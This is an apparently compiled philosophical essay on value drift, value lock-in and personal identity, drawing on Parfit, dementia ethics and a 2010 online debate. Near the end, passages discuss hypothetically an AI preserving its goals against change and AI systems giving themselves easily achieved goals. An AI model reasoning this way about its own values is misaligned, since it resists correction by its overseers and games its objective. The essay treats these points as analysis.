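# Value drift and personal identity: whether to preserve present values or let them change

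## What it means for values to change

Value drift is a change in what a person or a society ultimately cares about that comes neither from learning facts nor from reasoning the person endorses. Value change is the neutral term for any change in values, whatever the cause. The EA Forum's *Value drift*, a short reference entry for the effective altruism movement (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), uses "drift" in this broader sense, which includes wise changes. The practical dispute is whether people should protect their present values or let them change. The topic belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true.

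A woman of twenty-five might give a tenth of her salary to charity and expect to care less at fifty. She expects this because she will have a mortgage and colleagues with expensive tastes, not because she will have found a flaw in her reasons. On the little evidence there is, her expectation is reasonable. *Empirical data on value drift* (Savoie, 2018) looks back over five years at 38 people from Savoie's first year in effective altruism. Sixteen had devoted about half their lives to it, and nine of them stayed at that level. The other 22 had devoted about a tenth, and eight of them stayed at that level. These fractions are rough proxies for how much altruism mattered to them, not strictly for donations. Nobody moved up from the lower group. Most of those Savoie talked to about value drift had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

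These are one person's contacts, and Savoie suspects that more dedicated people were more likely to become friends, so the true loss may be larger. A more serious problem is that the counts combine changes in values with changes in action, so they show how often people did less but not how often their values changed. One reader, who had recently had a baby, objected that someone who cares as much as before but finds it harder to act has not drifted. People around her kept assuming that she had stopped wanting to do good. Savoie accepted that values and actions can change separately.

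A whole generation can be in the same position towards its grandchildren. In *Future value change*, the philosopher Hopster (2022) points out that the English treated birth outside marriage as a grave moral matter until the early twentieth century, and that it has arguably lost all moral significance there since. Chastity has lost much of its importance in the West. People now treat carbon emissions as a moral issue, and sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Anyone who knows this history should expect their grandchildren to reject some part of present morality, without knowing which part. *Choosing for changing selves I*, the first post in a Cardiff University blog series, says that changing values complicate both personal decisions, such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate, and societies' decisions about how to shape the far future.

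### Ends and means

A person cares about an ultimate value for its own sake and an instrumental value for what it brings. In *Premise one*, an essay arguing that human values are malleable, Ammann (2023) illustrates the difference with a yellow box. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in the box wants the box nearby. When he learns that it is empty, he loses interest in it but still likes chocolates as much as before.

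Lending at interest shows something similar on the scale of a civilisation, though the case is less clear. Munro (2011), in *Usury, Calvinism, and Credit in Protestant England*, explains that medieval Christian doctrine forbade lenders to demand anything beyond the principal. The ban covered every rate of interest, however low, and applied to loans to merchants as well as to the poor. Theologians argued that the borrower owned the money until the loan fell due, so whatever he earned with it was his, and a lender who claimed a share was stealing. They also took from Aristotle the idea that money is sterile: people made it for exchange, and it cannot naturally breed more money.

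The ban on charging interest weakened slowly. Calvin permitted interest on commercial loans but still forbade it on charitable loans to the needy. The English Parliament allowed interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, banned it again in 1552, restored the permission in 1571, and kept a legal maximum of some kind until 1854. By the 1780s the argument was largely about effects. In *Gulphs in Mankind's Career of Prosperity*, an extract from his *Defence of Usury* of 1787, Bentham argued against a legal maximum because "projectors", the promoters of new ventures, benefit other people too. Adam Smith opposed letting the interest rate float, but Bentham, as Persky recounts in *Retrospectives* (2007), held that any other policy must reduce total welfare.

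A person who condemned lending because she thought it ruined borrowers and produced nothing could drop her objection on learning that credit helps people build workshops, without caring any less about borrowers. *Did the Church Change Its Doctrine on Usury?*, a Catholic opinion piece in Crisis Magazine, defends the Church in the same way, arguing that the understanding of money changed but the moral doctrine did not.

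The acceptance of lending at interest probably came mostly from new beliefs about what lending does, but some of what people counted as unjust changed too. Most loans were already commercial when medieval theologians perfected the ban, and according to Munro, the popularity of these loans provoked them to refine its justification. They also knew the argument that a merchant who lends gives up the profit he could have made elsewhere. Aquinas and most others rejected it, partly because the lender would fix the sum in advance instead of proving an actual loss afterwards. That objection is about fairness in exchange, so figures on the growth of trade would not have refuted it. *Usury and its critics* gives a less flattering reading of the outcome, in which Bentham encouraged the West to divorce financial behaviour from ethics.

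### What counts as a change of values

Ammann argues against treating every change of values like the yellow box example, as a change in means while some deeper value stays fixed. On that view, if Garry comes to love poetry, he always wanted pleasure and has only found a new source of it. Ammann objects that one can always posit a deeper constant (chocolate for the sake of tasty food, tasty food for the sake of pleasure), and that a constant that fits every possible change explains none of them. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help predict whether he will come to like jazz.

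The reply succeeds against the sweeping claim, and it leaves the ordinary distinction between ends and means intact. A rough test for a single case is whether Garry would still want the poems if he were offered the same pleasure another way. If he would, he wants them for their own sake.

Ammann distinguishes three forms of genuine change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same matter, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals have moral claims and turns vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when a man who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. In refinement, an existing value becomes more exact or more elaborate, as when a woman who took honesty to mean never knowingly saying false things decides that it also rules out deceiving people with true statements.

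A real change of values must be substantial enough to show in how the person reasons and acts, and it must have been possible for it to go otherwise. Ammann thinks that without the second condition, an objector could redescribe the change as the unfolding of a value that was already there. For example, a child who hates all violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to defend the state's monopoly of force as the best way to limit violence. The child's early revulsion doesn't determine which. Someone who obeys at gunpoint hasn't changed values, because he is acting against values he still has.

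Ammann's main argument that values genuinely change is that people meet situations they could not already have had an attitude toward, because their minds are limited and their picture of the world is incomplete. New contraceptives, for example, raised questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that earlier generations had not had to settle.

The requirement that the change could have gone otherwise is the shakier of the two criteria. Ammann qualifies it with "in the relevant sense" but leaves the meaning of that phrase largely to common sense. A person who reasons her way to the only defensible conclusion could not, in one sense, have ended up anywhere else, yet it would be odd to deny that what she cares about has changed.

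### Four routes

Values change through new information, through reflection, through drift and through manipulation, and people often object to the route more than to the destination.

New information mostly changes instrumental values. Suppose a magistrate hangs people as witches because he believes they kill by magic. When he comes to believe that nobody can, he stops the hangings, but his horror of murder is unchanged.

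Endorsed reflection can change ultimate values. The woman with the narrow idea of honesty notices that her careful half-truths deceive her friends. She asks what she minded about lying, and widens her idea of honesty. She can give her reasons, and she stands by the way she reached them. Sometimes the process starts from a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, such as the wish to become more generous. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose work Ammann draws on, uses the term "aspiration" for the pursuit of such a wish, in which a person works towards valuing something, such as fine cooking, before she can fully see what is good about it.

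In unguided drift, a person has no reasons to give for the change in her values. A young altruist, for example, moves to another city for work and makes new friends who do not give to charity. Ten years later the subject bores her, although nobody argued her out of her earlier views.

Manipulation occurs when someone deliberately changes a person's values by means that bypass the person's judgement. For example, a sect cuts a recruit off from his family and keeps him short of sleep until he shares the leader's devotion. A gunman can also make him obey, but without changing what he values. Strictly, the definition of value drift covers manipulation too, since neither learning nor endorsed reasoning produced the change. Manipulation deserves its own name because the recruit, unlike the drifting altruist, has a complaint against someone.

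Real changes in values are rarely purely reasoned or purely drift. Suppose the altruist also reads that her favourite charity achieves less than it claimed, and decides after some thought that she owes more to her own children than she used to believe. Both conclusions may be sound. But her new friends sent her the article, and she was already tired of giving when she thought about what she owed her children. The reader who objected to Savoie's figures also suggested that people's actions usually change first and that they then derive their values from what they are doing. If so, people may come up with reasons to justify a drift that has already happened.

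A person's later approval of a change in her values doesn't show that the change was legitimate, because a recruit to a sect approves too. She has to be able to endorse the process that changed her values, and to judge it by something other than the values it gave her. Many ordinary changes of heart meet this demanding condition only in part.

### Lock-in and its degrees

Lock-in is an arrangement that makes present values very hard to change or displace later. It comes in degrees. The altruist can promise a friend that she will keep giving, though she can break the promise if she accepts some embarrassment. She can also pay into a donor-advised fund, an account whose money she can direct to charities but cannot take back. Savoie recommends these funds for this reason. Her values can still change after the money is committed. Societies have stronger devices, such as a constitutional clause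 that no simple majority can repeal. The most extreme form is a permanent institution with the power to enforce its founders' purposes on everyone who comes after.

Some writers use "lock-in" only for cases where change has become impossible. EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, uses a looser definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Because "notable" has no exact threshold, lock-in has none either. This definition also covers rulers who could change their minds but never will, whom a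 definition based on impossibility would exclude.

People might also lock in their own values. Forethought imagines a zealot who uses a future self-modification technique to ensure that no evidence can change his faith. Unlike the donor's fund, this would fix the values themselves.

### Whether later values can be better

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, later values can be better as later astronomy is better, by being closer to the facts, and a generation that locks in its morality may lock in its mistakes. But realism does not guarantee that later values will be closer to the facts. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that makes them epistemically defective, meaning roughly that people would hold them whether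 or not they were true. If a process that doesn't track moral truth produced some present values, another such process could produce the values that replace them.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind, so for them any standard for calling some values better than others has to come from somebody's values. The present generation can still count some later values as improvements, because its grandchildren might know more, contradict themselves less, or be the generous people it wished to become, but it can't appeal to anything beyond such standards. If the grandchildren come to despise generosity and are glad of it, their grandparents' values condemn the change, their own approve it, and no further fact settles the disagreement. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has pressed the question of how much past moral change was progress and how much was drift. For an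 anti-realist, the answer depends on whose standard is used.

Neither realism nor anti-realism about values settles whether to resist change. A realist may fear that drift leads away from the truth, and an anti-realist may happen to value openness. Three other arguments bear on the question more directly. The first, which Ben Goertzel, Robin Hanson and Vladimir Nesov disputed in 2010, favors preserving present values because anyone who cares about something has reason to prevent a future in which nobody acts on that care. The second treats a person's present values as a compromise among the people with different values whom she might become. The third argues by analogy with the past that people should tolerate the kind of change they would defend even in their ancestors' place, and reserve caution for change whose cause, speed or reach has no close precedent.

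## Whether a person survives a change of values

A young altruist who expects to lose interest in charity may feel that the woman she becomes won't really be her. If she is right, losing her values would be a little like dying, and she would have a strong reason to guard against it. *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit, gives the best-known account of how a living person could become, in part, someone else.

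### Parfit on connectedness

People tend to assume that the question of whether some future person will be them must always have a yes or no answer. Parfit traced this assumption to a belief in a deep further fact about each person, such as a soul, beyond the continuity of body and mind. He was a Reductionist, meaning he thought there was no such fact. Suppose we know what a woman of fifty remembers of being twenty-five, which of her old intentions she carried out, and how much of her character has lasted. On Parfit's view, there is nothing more to find out about whether she is the same person.

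Psychological connectedness consists of direct links like these. Psychological continuity requires only overlapping chains of them. *PHI 350 Parfit*, a university handout, points out that continuity is therefore transitive, while connectedness is not. At forty-five, a woman may remember much of being twenty. At seventy, she may remember much of being forty-five but almost nothing of being twenty. She is then continuous with her twenty-year-old self but barely connected to her. Parfit thought connectedness was perhaps the more important of the two.

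Connectedness comes in degrees because the links vary in number and strength. It weakens even without a dramatic event. Parfit could remember very little of his life twenty years before he wrote the book, a detail that Beck (1989) later used against him in *Parfit and the Russians*. Values are among the links, along with temperament, beliefs, tastes and ambitions. So a person who changes her values loses some connectedness to her earlier self, and how much depends on what else changes.

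Parfit thought that moral claims could weaken along with the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves. He imagined a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize and now confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought this man may no longer deserve punishment. He answered the objection that it was just as much the man's crime by comparing it to complicity, which has degrees even though every accomplice is just as much an accomplice. He made similar claims about promises, and he thought that weaker connections to one's future self could justify caring less about that self.

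Connectedness measures how far a person has moved from an earlier self. It doesn't measure whether she has moved for the better.

### The young Russian

Parfit applied the idea to values in the case of a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who asks for her consent as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and declares that he releases her from the promise.

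Ordinarily the husband's request would release his wife, since a person who has received a promise can waive it. The exception is when something clouds his judgement. A friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes may ignore the smoker's begging, and Odysseus's crew could ignore him while the Sirens sang. But the middle-aged husband is thinking clearly. According to Parfit, the wife can believe that she is still bound only if she thinks that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She may feel that the young socialist she loved and married is gone, and that she owes him loyalty as she might owe it to someone dead.

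Parfit found this way of thinking natural, and it explains how someone could have a duty to another person's earlier self that the later self cannot cancel. But the duty is the wife's, and it comes from her promise. The case gives no reason for the husband to keep serving ideals he no longer holds, or for a stranger, who promised nothing, to take the young man's side.

Beck accepted Parfit's rules about promises for the sake of argument and found that they created a problem for the couple. If one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. Parfit's partial answer is that the promise binds only the wife, while the deed disposes of the land. But the same problem then applies to the deed, because the young man has still given away what, by his own account, will belong to somebody else.

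If the roughly twenty years that have passed are enough to make the husband a new self, they may have made the wife one too, in which case she never gave the promise. If she is only partly a new self, she is still partly bound. But then the husband is also only partly a new self. He has kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole young man, including the parts of him that had nothing to do with socialism, so he keeps some right to release her. Beck thought no one could say whether her remaining obligation and his remaining right cancel out. He added that a marriage vow lapses when a spouse dies, so if losing his ideals counts as the young man's death, the woman is his widow, and the document, which requires a wife's consent, no longer refers to her.

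Parfit admitted that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins and that people can choose when to speak of one. He thought that others would usually see through an insincere choice, such as a robber's claim that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. That is a fair answer to the robber, but people can sincerely disagree about whether someone has become a new self during a marriage.

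The example also gets some of its force from the content of the young man's ideals. Suppose he had despised the peasants, signed a deed giving the estates to a cousin who would evict them, and made his wife promise to hold him to it. In middle age he softens and begs her to revoke the deed. The links between the two selves could be as weak as in Parfit's version, yet few people would admire a wife who refused. If so, our sympathy with the original wife comes partly from thinking the young man was right about the land.

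### Whether people are their values

The young Russian called his ideals essential to him. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should stop talking this way. He argues on his blog that you are not your values, because you existed before you took them up. He makes this argument because he believes the cultural processes that gave people their shared values are badly broken, and he wants people to be able to consider this.

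Several of Hanson's readers disagreed. One had formed his strongest values at about sixteen and said he would rather die than have one or two of them permanently reset to the human average. Another complained that Hanson was assuming an unchanging essence beneath the values. That complaint seems wrong, because the ordinary continuity of a woman's body and mind is enough for us to believe that she existed when she was six and had never heard of charity.

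Hanson's point about timing is true, but it leaves open how much a person loses when her values go. A pianist existed before she could play, but losing the use of her hands would still be terrible for her. A value is also hard to criticise except from the standpoint of another. Someone who asks whether her culture has given her bad values will judge them by, say, her concern for honesty or for her children. She can examine her values one at a time this way without needing a self that stands outside all of them.

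Stuart Armstrong treats identity as something people have preferences about. In a research agenda on how an AI system might work out what a person wants, he separates "identity preferences" from preferences about the world and from meta-preferences. Whether a person survives a change of values then depends partly on what she wants to keep about herself. She may care very much about remaining a loyal friend and hardly at all about whether she still likes opera at sixty.

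Another person may want above all to learn from experience, and may see growth as part of who she is. If she fixed her opinions at twenty-five to protect herself, she would lose something she considers part of herself. Her view seems closer to how most people live than the young Russian's does. For example, few parents would say that a daughter who outgrew her contempt for old people had partly ceased to exist.

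Preferences about identity can drift like any others. A curious student may become a complacent professor who no longer minds that he has stopped learning. The professor may see this change as growth, though his earlier self would have seen it as a loss.

### What people think survives

Ordinary judgements about whether someone is still the same person depend heavily on moral character. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied how families see relatives with dementia. *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, a review of this research by Urminsky and Bartels, reports that families saw a greater loss of the person in forms of dementia that change moral behaviour than in forms that mainly damage memory or other mental abilities. This gives some support to the young Russian, who expected to vanish with his ideals. But a disease that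 makes a man callous also hurts his relatives, and their hurt may affect their answers. Other studies have found that people also judge continuity to be greater when someone keeps memories of his own life.

People seem to judge their own continuity differently. When Chen, Urminsky and Bartels asked people how much various changes would disrupt it, they did not consistently rate any one kind of change, moral or otherwise, as the most disruptive. They rated a change as more disruptive when they thought the changed feature was causally tied to more of their other features. On this account, a man whose faith shapes his friendships, politics and diet would find losing it more disruptive than losing a taste for jazz, which may affect nothing else. This helps explain why changes in values often, but not always, feel like threats to the self.

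The direction of the change also matters, since changes for the worse seem to break continuity more than changes for the better. Research by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that when a very cruel person becomes very kind, people tend to say that she has revealed her "true self". People judge what is better or worse by their own moral beliefs, so an admirer of the young Russian's socialism would probably say that the middle-aged husband had betrayed his true self, while a neighbouring landowner might say that he had finally revealed it.

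These findings are a problem for anyone who argues that we should prevent a change of values because the person would no longer be herself. If people judge that she would no longer be herself partly because they already dislike the change, that judgement gives them no independent reason to prevent it. The altruist who thinks that her less generous future self would be a stranger may be expressing her low opinion of that future self.

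A less troubling explanation for part of this pattern is that people generally expect to improve, so an improvement may leave their sense of continuity intact. Molouki and Bartels tried to separate improvement from expectation by independently varying whether a change was good or bad and whether people expected it. In other studies they varied whether people wanted it. Improvements disrupted continuity less overall, but the changes that disrupted it least were those that matched people's expectations and desires. This fits the woman for whom growth is part of who she is, since becoming wiser will not feel like losing herself if she expects and wants it.

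People are not very good at predicting how much they will change, however. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson gave the name "end-of-history illusion" to the belief that one has changed a great deal in the past but will change little from now on. Their 2013 paper covered more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who either described how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

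The method is weak because it compares one group's predictions with another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers could check their results against a survey that had measured the same Americans about a decade apart, and it also showed more change than people predicted. They had no such check for values. Predictions can also hide an expectation of change. A woman may be sure that her values will change without knowing in which direction, so her best guess on each line of a questionnaire is that she will stay where she is. Adding up those guesses makes it look as though she expected no change.

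Despite these doubts, the finding fits the early confidence of Savoie's altruists. Someone who asks whether she will still be the same person in twenty years probably underestimates how much she will change.

What people believe about their survival can affect how they treat their future selves. Bartels and Urminsky had college seniors about to graduate read a description of life after college, which said either that graduation has a major effect on a person's identity or that identity stays fixed. In a real lottery, the students then chose between a gift certificate worth $120 in a week and certificates worth between $120 and $240 in a year. Those who had read that they would change a lot were more likely to take the earlier prize.

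Parfit would have thought less concern could be rational here. The experiment shows only that people do care less about a future self who seems more distant, so it can't settle whether he was right. The result should worry anyone who regards her future self as a stranger, since it suggests she may give that stranger's interests too little thought.

### Former values in dementia

The husband in Parfit's story can explain why he changed his mind. A person with dementia can lose a value together with the ability to understand it, which makes dementia a harder test of whether former values keep any claim. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, describes a Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease and lives fairly contentedly in a care home. His children discover that he walks around the common areas half undressed. He doesn't mind, but they know that he used to think privacy and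 propriety essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell, who also has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms that she once cared a great deal about keeping in the family.

Franklin-Hall asks only what is good for Mr. Amato and Ms. Bell, setting aside their children's interests and any right the two may have to govern their own lives. On what he calls the Presentist Model, their former values have no bearing on what is good for them. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser takes roughly this view, and thinks it is nonsense to say that privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment.

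Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska defend versions of the Status Model, on which a person's present outlook has sole authority as long as she retains some important capacity. Once she loses it, her former values count again. Dworkin takes this capacity to be a view of one's life as a whole. In her later work, Jaworska requires only that the person still care about something. Franklin-Hall objects that, on Jaworska's version, former values can stop counting and later count again. Suppose Ms. Bell, at eighty-five, has stopped caring about the heirlooms but still cares about making people happy. Jaworska's version implies that keeping the heirlooms in the family is no longer good for her, but becomes good for her again if by eighty-eight she cares about nothing. He also finds it strange that whether an old commitment counts should depend on whether she still cares about something unrelated.

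His own proposal, the Revision Model, applies to each value separately. A former value still counts if the person is not answerable for having lost it. She is answerable if she can still understand and appreciate what she used to value and why, so that it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. If dementia has destroyed that ability, she never revised the value, and it remains her last real judgment on the matter, although what she cares about now also counts.

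A person who gives up a value thinks she has learned better, so the old value carries no more weight with her than a belief she has abandoned. An onlooker may disagree that she has learned better. But Franklin-Hall argues that an onlooker who wants to respect her as someone who makes up her own mind must treat her later judgements as replacing the earlier ones, rather than weigh them together as though she held them all at once. Franklin-Hall's example is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor for life and is now happily married with a child. Don finds his old outlook alien, though he can still see what appealed to him about it, and so his values as a bachelor no longer bear on what is good for him.

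By this test, the Russian husband's present values define his interests. He can remember why he wanted to give the land away and now rejects those reasons. His wife's promise may still bind her, but she can't claim to be keeping it for his own good.

Franklin-Hall applies the same test to people who drift. Someone busy with other things may let her ideals fade without deciding against them, and he counts her as answerable as long as she could have thought about them. The old values of the altruist who changed cities and friends would therefore have no more claim on her than if she had argued herself out of them. This is the least convincing part of the view. If we ask her why she changed her mind, she may honestly say that she never did. Franklin-Hall values present judgements because people reach them by making up their minds, but she has only the ability to do so. We could reasonably give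 her old values some weight until she uses it. The account also leaves aside people whose values someone else has manipulated, such as a recruit to a sect, who may still be able to describe what he used to care about.

The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins holds that nothing can directly benefit a person at a given time unless he responds well to it then, or would if he knew about it. This gives the Presentist a better argument than the claim that what people don't notice can't hurt them. Franklin-Hall tests the principle with the case of Jay, who has long hoped that his daughter will forgive him. She leaves a message forgiving him when he is so ill that the call merely annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. Hawkins's principle implies that her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks that it did, because his annoyance came from the illness rather than his settled view. He argues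 that if we disregard Jay's reaction while ill to find what he really cares about, we need little more to justify disregarding reactions caused by dementia.

His inference from Jay's case to Mr. Amato's is weaker than he suggests. Jay would have been glad once he felt better, whereas Mr. Amato will not recover his concern for privacy. Still, most people would think that destroying the manuscript of a scholar's last book wrongs him, even if dementia has left him unable to understand it. That intuition is hard to explain if only present attitudes count.

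Where old and new values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before the illness and asking what she would want if she could see her present self, sympathised with what that self enjoys, and knew she was about to be in its position. This lets the earlier outlook decide, which he accepts because only the unimpaired person can consider both outlooks. The same reasoning would not justify overruling an ordinary change of values, because the later person can usually consider both outlooks and has lived with both.

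Dementia also shows that establishing whether someone is the same person does little to settle what they are owed after their values change. Franklin-Hall notes that some patients have lost a former value but kept so much memory and personality that they are plainly the same people.

### Whether a changed person's values count for less

Hawkins (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about much more drastic changes. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, she compares two invented women. Sharon is a talented painter who suffers from recurrent depression and has come to see it as something that comes with her talent. A drug would end the depression but alter her personality, so that she would give up art for other work. She would then have lasting relationships and achieve more than she does now, and she would be glad she had taken the drug. Chloe, whose life is going fairly well, learns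 of a procedure that would erase all her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. Hawkins thinks, as most readers probably will, that the change would be good for Sharon but not for Chloe.

Hawkins doubts that Chloe would cease to exist, and borrows an example from Bernard Williams. If you learned that someone was going to wipe your mind, fill it with another person's memories and then torture whoever was left, it would make sense to fear the torture. This suggests that you would still be there to feel it. Philosophers who think that we are essentially persons, and that psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, will disagree.

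Another reply is that Chloe would survive but would no longer be the same self, in the sense people mean when they ask who they really are. Sharon's case is a problem for this reply, because theories of the self, whether based on a person's values or on the story she tells about her life, are vague about how much change makes a new self. Within a few years Sharon would care very little about most of what had once mattered to her, and she might have to admit that she was never as deep as she thought. If that makes her a new self too, then becoming a new self can be good for a person.

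Hawkins instead argues that people who change radically usually lose a great deal in the transition. A person who no longer fits her friends, her work or her projects has to find new ones, and finding good ones takes years. Sharon has little to lose and a great deal to gain, while Chloe would have to give up a decent life. If Chloe's life were miserable and offered no better prospects, Hawkins allows that even the scientist's procedure might be worth it. On this account, remaining oneself matters mainly because so many good things in a person's life depend on it.

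Hawkins presents this as a sketch, and it assumes that what is good for a person later doesn't depend at all on what she wants now. A defender of present values would reject that. On that assumption, Sharon's present love of art counts against the drug only through what she would lose by giving it up. But the comparison between the two women doesn't need the assumption, and it is enough to show that being a different self need not mean being worse off.

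Suppose the altruist is right that the woman of fifty will be someone else. Being someone else would not make that woman's values count for less. The altruist wouldn't think herself entitled to make her sister's choices, and if her future self is just as separate from her, she seems to have less right to bind that self in advance than she would if they were the same person. Even if they are the same person, the younger one has no automatic authority over the older, as Don's bachelor self has none over Don. How much weight each self should get is a separate question, for which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a rule.

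The altruist's worry may have little to do with her own survival. When she stops giving, the people her money would have helped lose the most, and they lose just as much whether or not she is still the same person.

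## The argument for preserving present values

The altruist can guard against losing interest for the sake of the people her money would help. The general argument has four steps:

1. A person judges possible futures by the values she has now.
2. A successor with different values, whether her own later self or a descendant, will try to bring about different outcomes.
3. Those outcomes will be worse, by her present values, than the ones a successor who shared her values would have aimed at.
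4. She therefore has a reason to prevent the change.

*Preference stability*, an essay on how goal-directed agents treat their own goals, illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, which he regards as bad. He doesn't need to believe that the murderer would be someone else, or to care about keeping his own character pure. The choice is harder if he is repeatedly offered pills that each change him only slightly.

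*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the argument for preserving present values to a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that always does whatever it expects will produce the most paperclips. When this AI considers whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal, it can only compare how many paperclips each goal would produce, and keeping its current goal will nearly always produce more. The paper also describes a possible exception, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximizer's own goal gives it a reason to obey.

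Erratio, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, asks what Gandhi should do if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI. He might take the pill if he wanted as few deaths as possible, but he would refuse if his principle was never to kill. The argument therefore gives a reason to preserve present values, but other effects can outweigh it, and it applies most directly to values about outcomes.

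### The exchange of 2010

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, rejected the claim that an advanced AI would probably have no use for human beings unless its builders could prove its design safe. He also wrote that human values had always evolved and would probably keep evolving alongside AI. Hanson agreed that it was acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. He argued similarly in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion* that worries about AI's values depend little on how artificial our descendants are.

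Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, compared Goertzel and Hanson's attitude toward losing present values with a common way of coping with death. People want to live but know they almost certainly can't avoid dying, so some persuade themselves that death is an illusion and others that it is good. Whether anyone can prevent a loss and whether it is bad are separate questions. Nesov added that people notice a sudden change of values but accept a gradual one, though both can lead to the same future.

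Nesov is right to separate the question of whether value drift can be avoided from the question of whether it is acceptable. A doctor who can't save a patient can still think the death is bad. One reader objected that anyone whose ultimate aim was to square the circle should stop wanting to once he learned it was impossible. That is good advice about how to spend one's time, but it doesn't show that an unavoidable outcome is acceptable.

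Another reader raised a stronger objection. He thought it would be wonderful to be undisputed ruler of the universe, but he wasn't trying to become that and thought trying would be counterproductive. If every shortfall from the best imaginable future counts as a loss, we lose something whatever we do, and knowing this helps us very little in deciding how to act. Hanson already concedes some loss when he writes "if not ideal". He and Nesov disagree about how large that loss is, and how much people should risk or give up to prevent it.

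The comparison with death adds little to Nesov's case. A reader of *Value Deathism* doubted that the same habits of thought lead people to accept both death and changes in values, because most people who think about the ethics of AI are confused for a long time, whereas the question of whether death is bad is not confusing. Goertzel and Hanson could also be right even if they were consoling themselves.

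They may also have meant something different by "our values". One participant distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from those common to every human civilisation so far, such as the belief that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life. People who point out that values have always changed usually have the modern values in mind. Losing all the common values would be much worse, and past changes in sexual morality or attitudes to lending give little reason to be relaxed about it.

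### By whose standard

Nesov wrote that if values drift, the future will not be "optimized" and will be much worse than it could have been. Several readers replied that a future can be optimised only relative to some standard. A future shaped by new values will be worse by the old standard and better by the new one, though probably not the best possible by either.

The reply exposes an omission in Nesov's wording, but the argument survives it. Matt Simpson, commenting on a follow-up post by red75 (2010), *What does it mean to optimize future?*, restated the claim so that it uses only one standard. Let U be a function that gives each possible future a score according to a person's present values. Nesov's claim is then that

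U(future in which descendants share her values) is far greater than U(future in which their values drift).

This inequality doesn't compare her satisfaction with her descendants'. It compares two futures by her values, as Gandhi does when he considers the pill.

This argument is clear, but it applies equally to anyone, whatever their values. Her descendants will have an equally good reason to preserve their own values, and they may be glad that she failed to preserve hers. One participant pointed out that everyone has already been through a change like this at puberty. A nine-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting might gladly take a pill to make sure he never wanted to do it. He would be right by his own standard, but few adults wish they had taken such a pill.

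Someone might say that we should therefore judge each period by the values people hold at the time. A short formula shows what is wrong with this. Let V₀ be a person's present values, V₁ and V₂ her values in the next two years, and s₁ and s₂ the states of the world in those years. If she judges the future by her present values, she tries to maximise

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂).

If she judges each year by the values she will have in it, she tries to maximise

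V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂).

A person can increase her later approval without improving anything, by becoming someone who is delighted with whatever happens. A participant in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* made this point about AI systems, which would immediately give themselves goals that were very easy to achieve. If later approval were the only standard, Gandhi should accept a pill that would turn him into a murderer, provided it made him an exceptionally contented one. This is a strong reason to think that later approval cannot be all that matters.

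People seem to judge such cases by V₀. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay arguing that people value more than pleasant experiences, considers a simulated world in which someone could fall in love with a character who has no mind. Its author would refuse to enter even if a pill would make him forget it was a simulation, because "that’s simply not where I’m trying to steer the future". People also care about events they will never experience. When one of Nesov's readers said that he gave no weight to anything after his death, another replied that he would surely refuse $1,000 a year before his death if accepting meant his family would be tortured a minute after it.

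The argument also applies to utilitarians, even though they treat many attachments as replaceable. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* points out that, on most utilitarian views, a man should in principle take a pill that swaps his attachments for others if it would increase his well-being. Most of these views even imply that we should force him to take it if he refused, setting aside the effects on other people. But a utilitarian who recommends this treats the attachments as replaceable because she ultimately values well-being. She would have the same reason as Gandhi to refuse a pill that made her indifferent to it.

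### How much a successor's values matter

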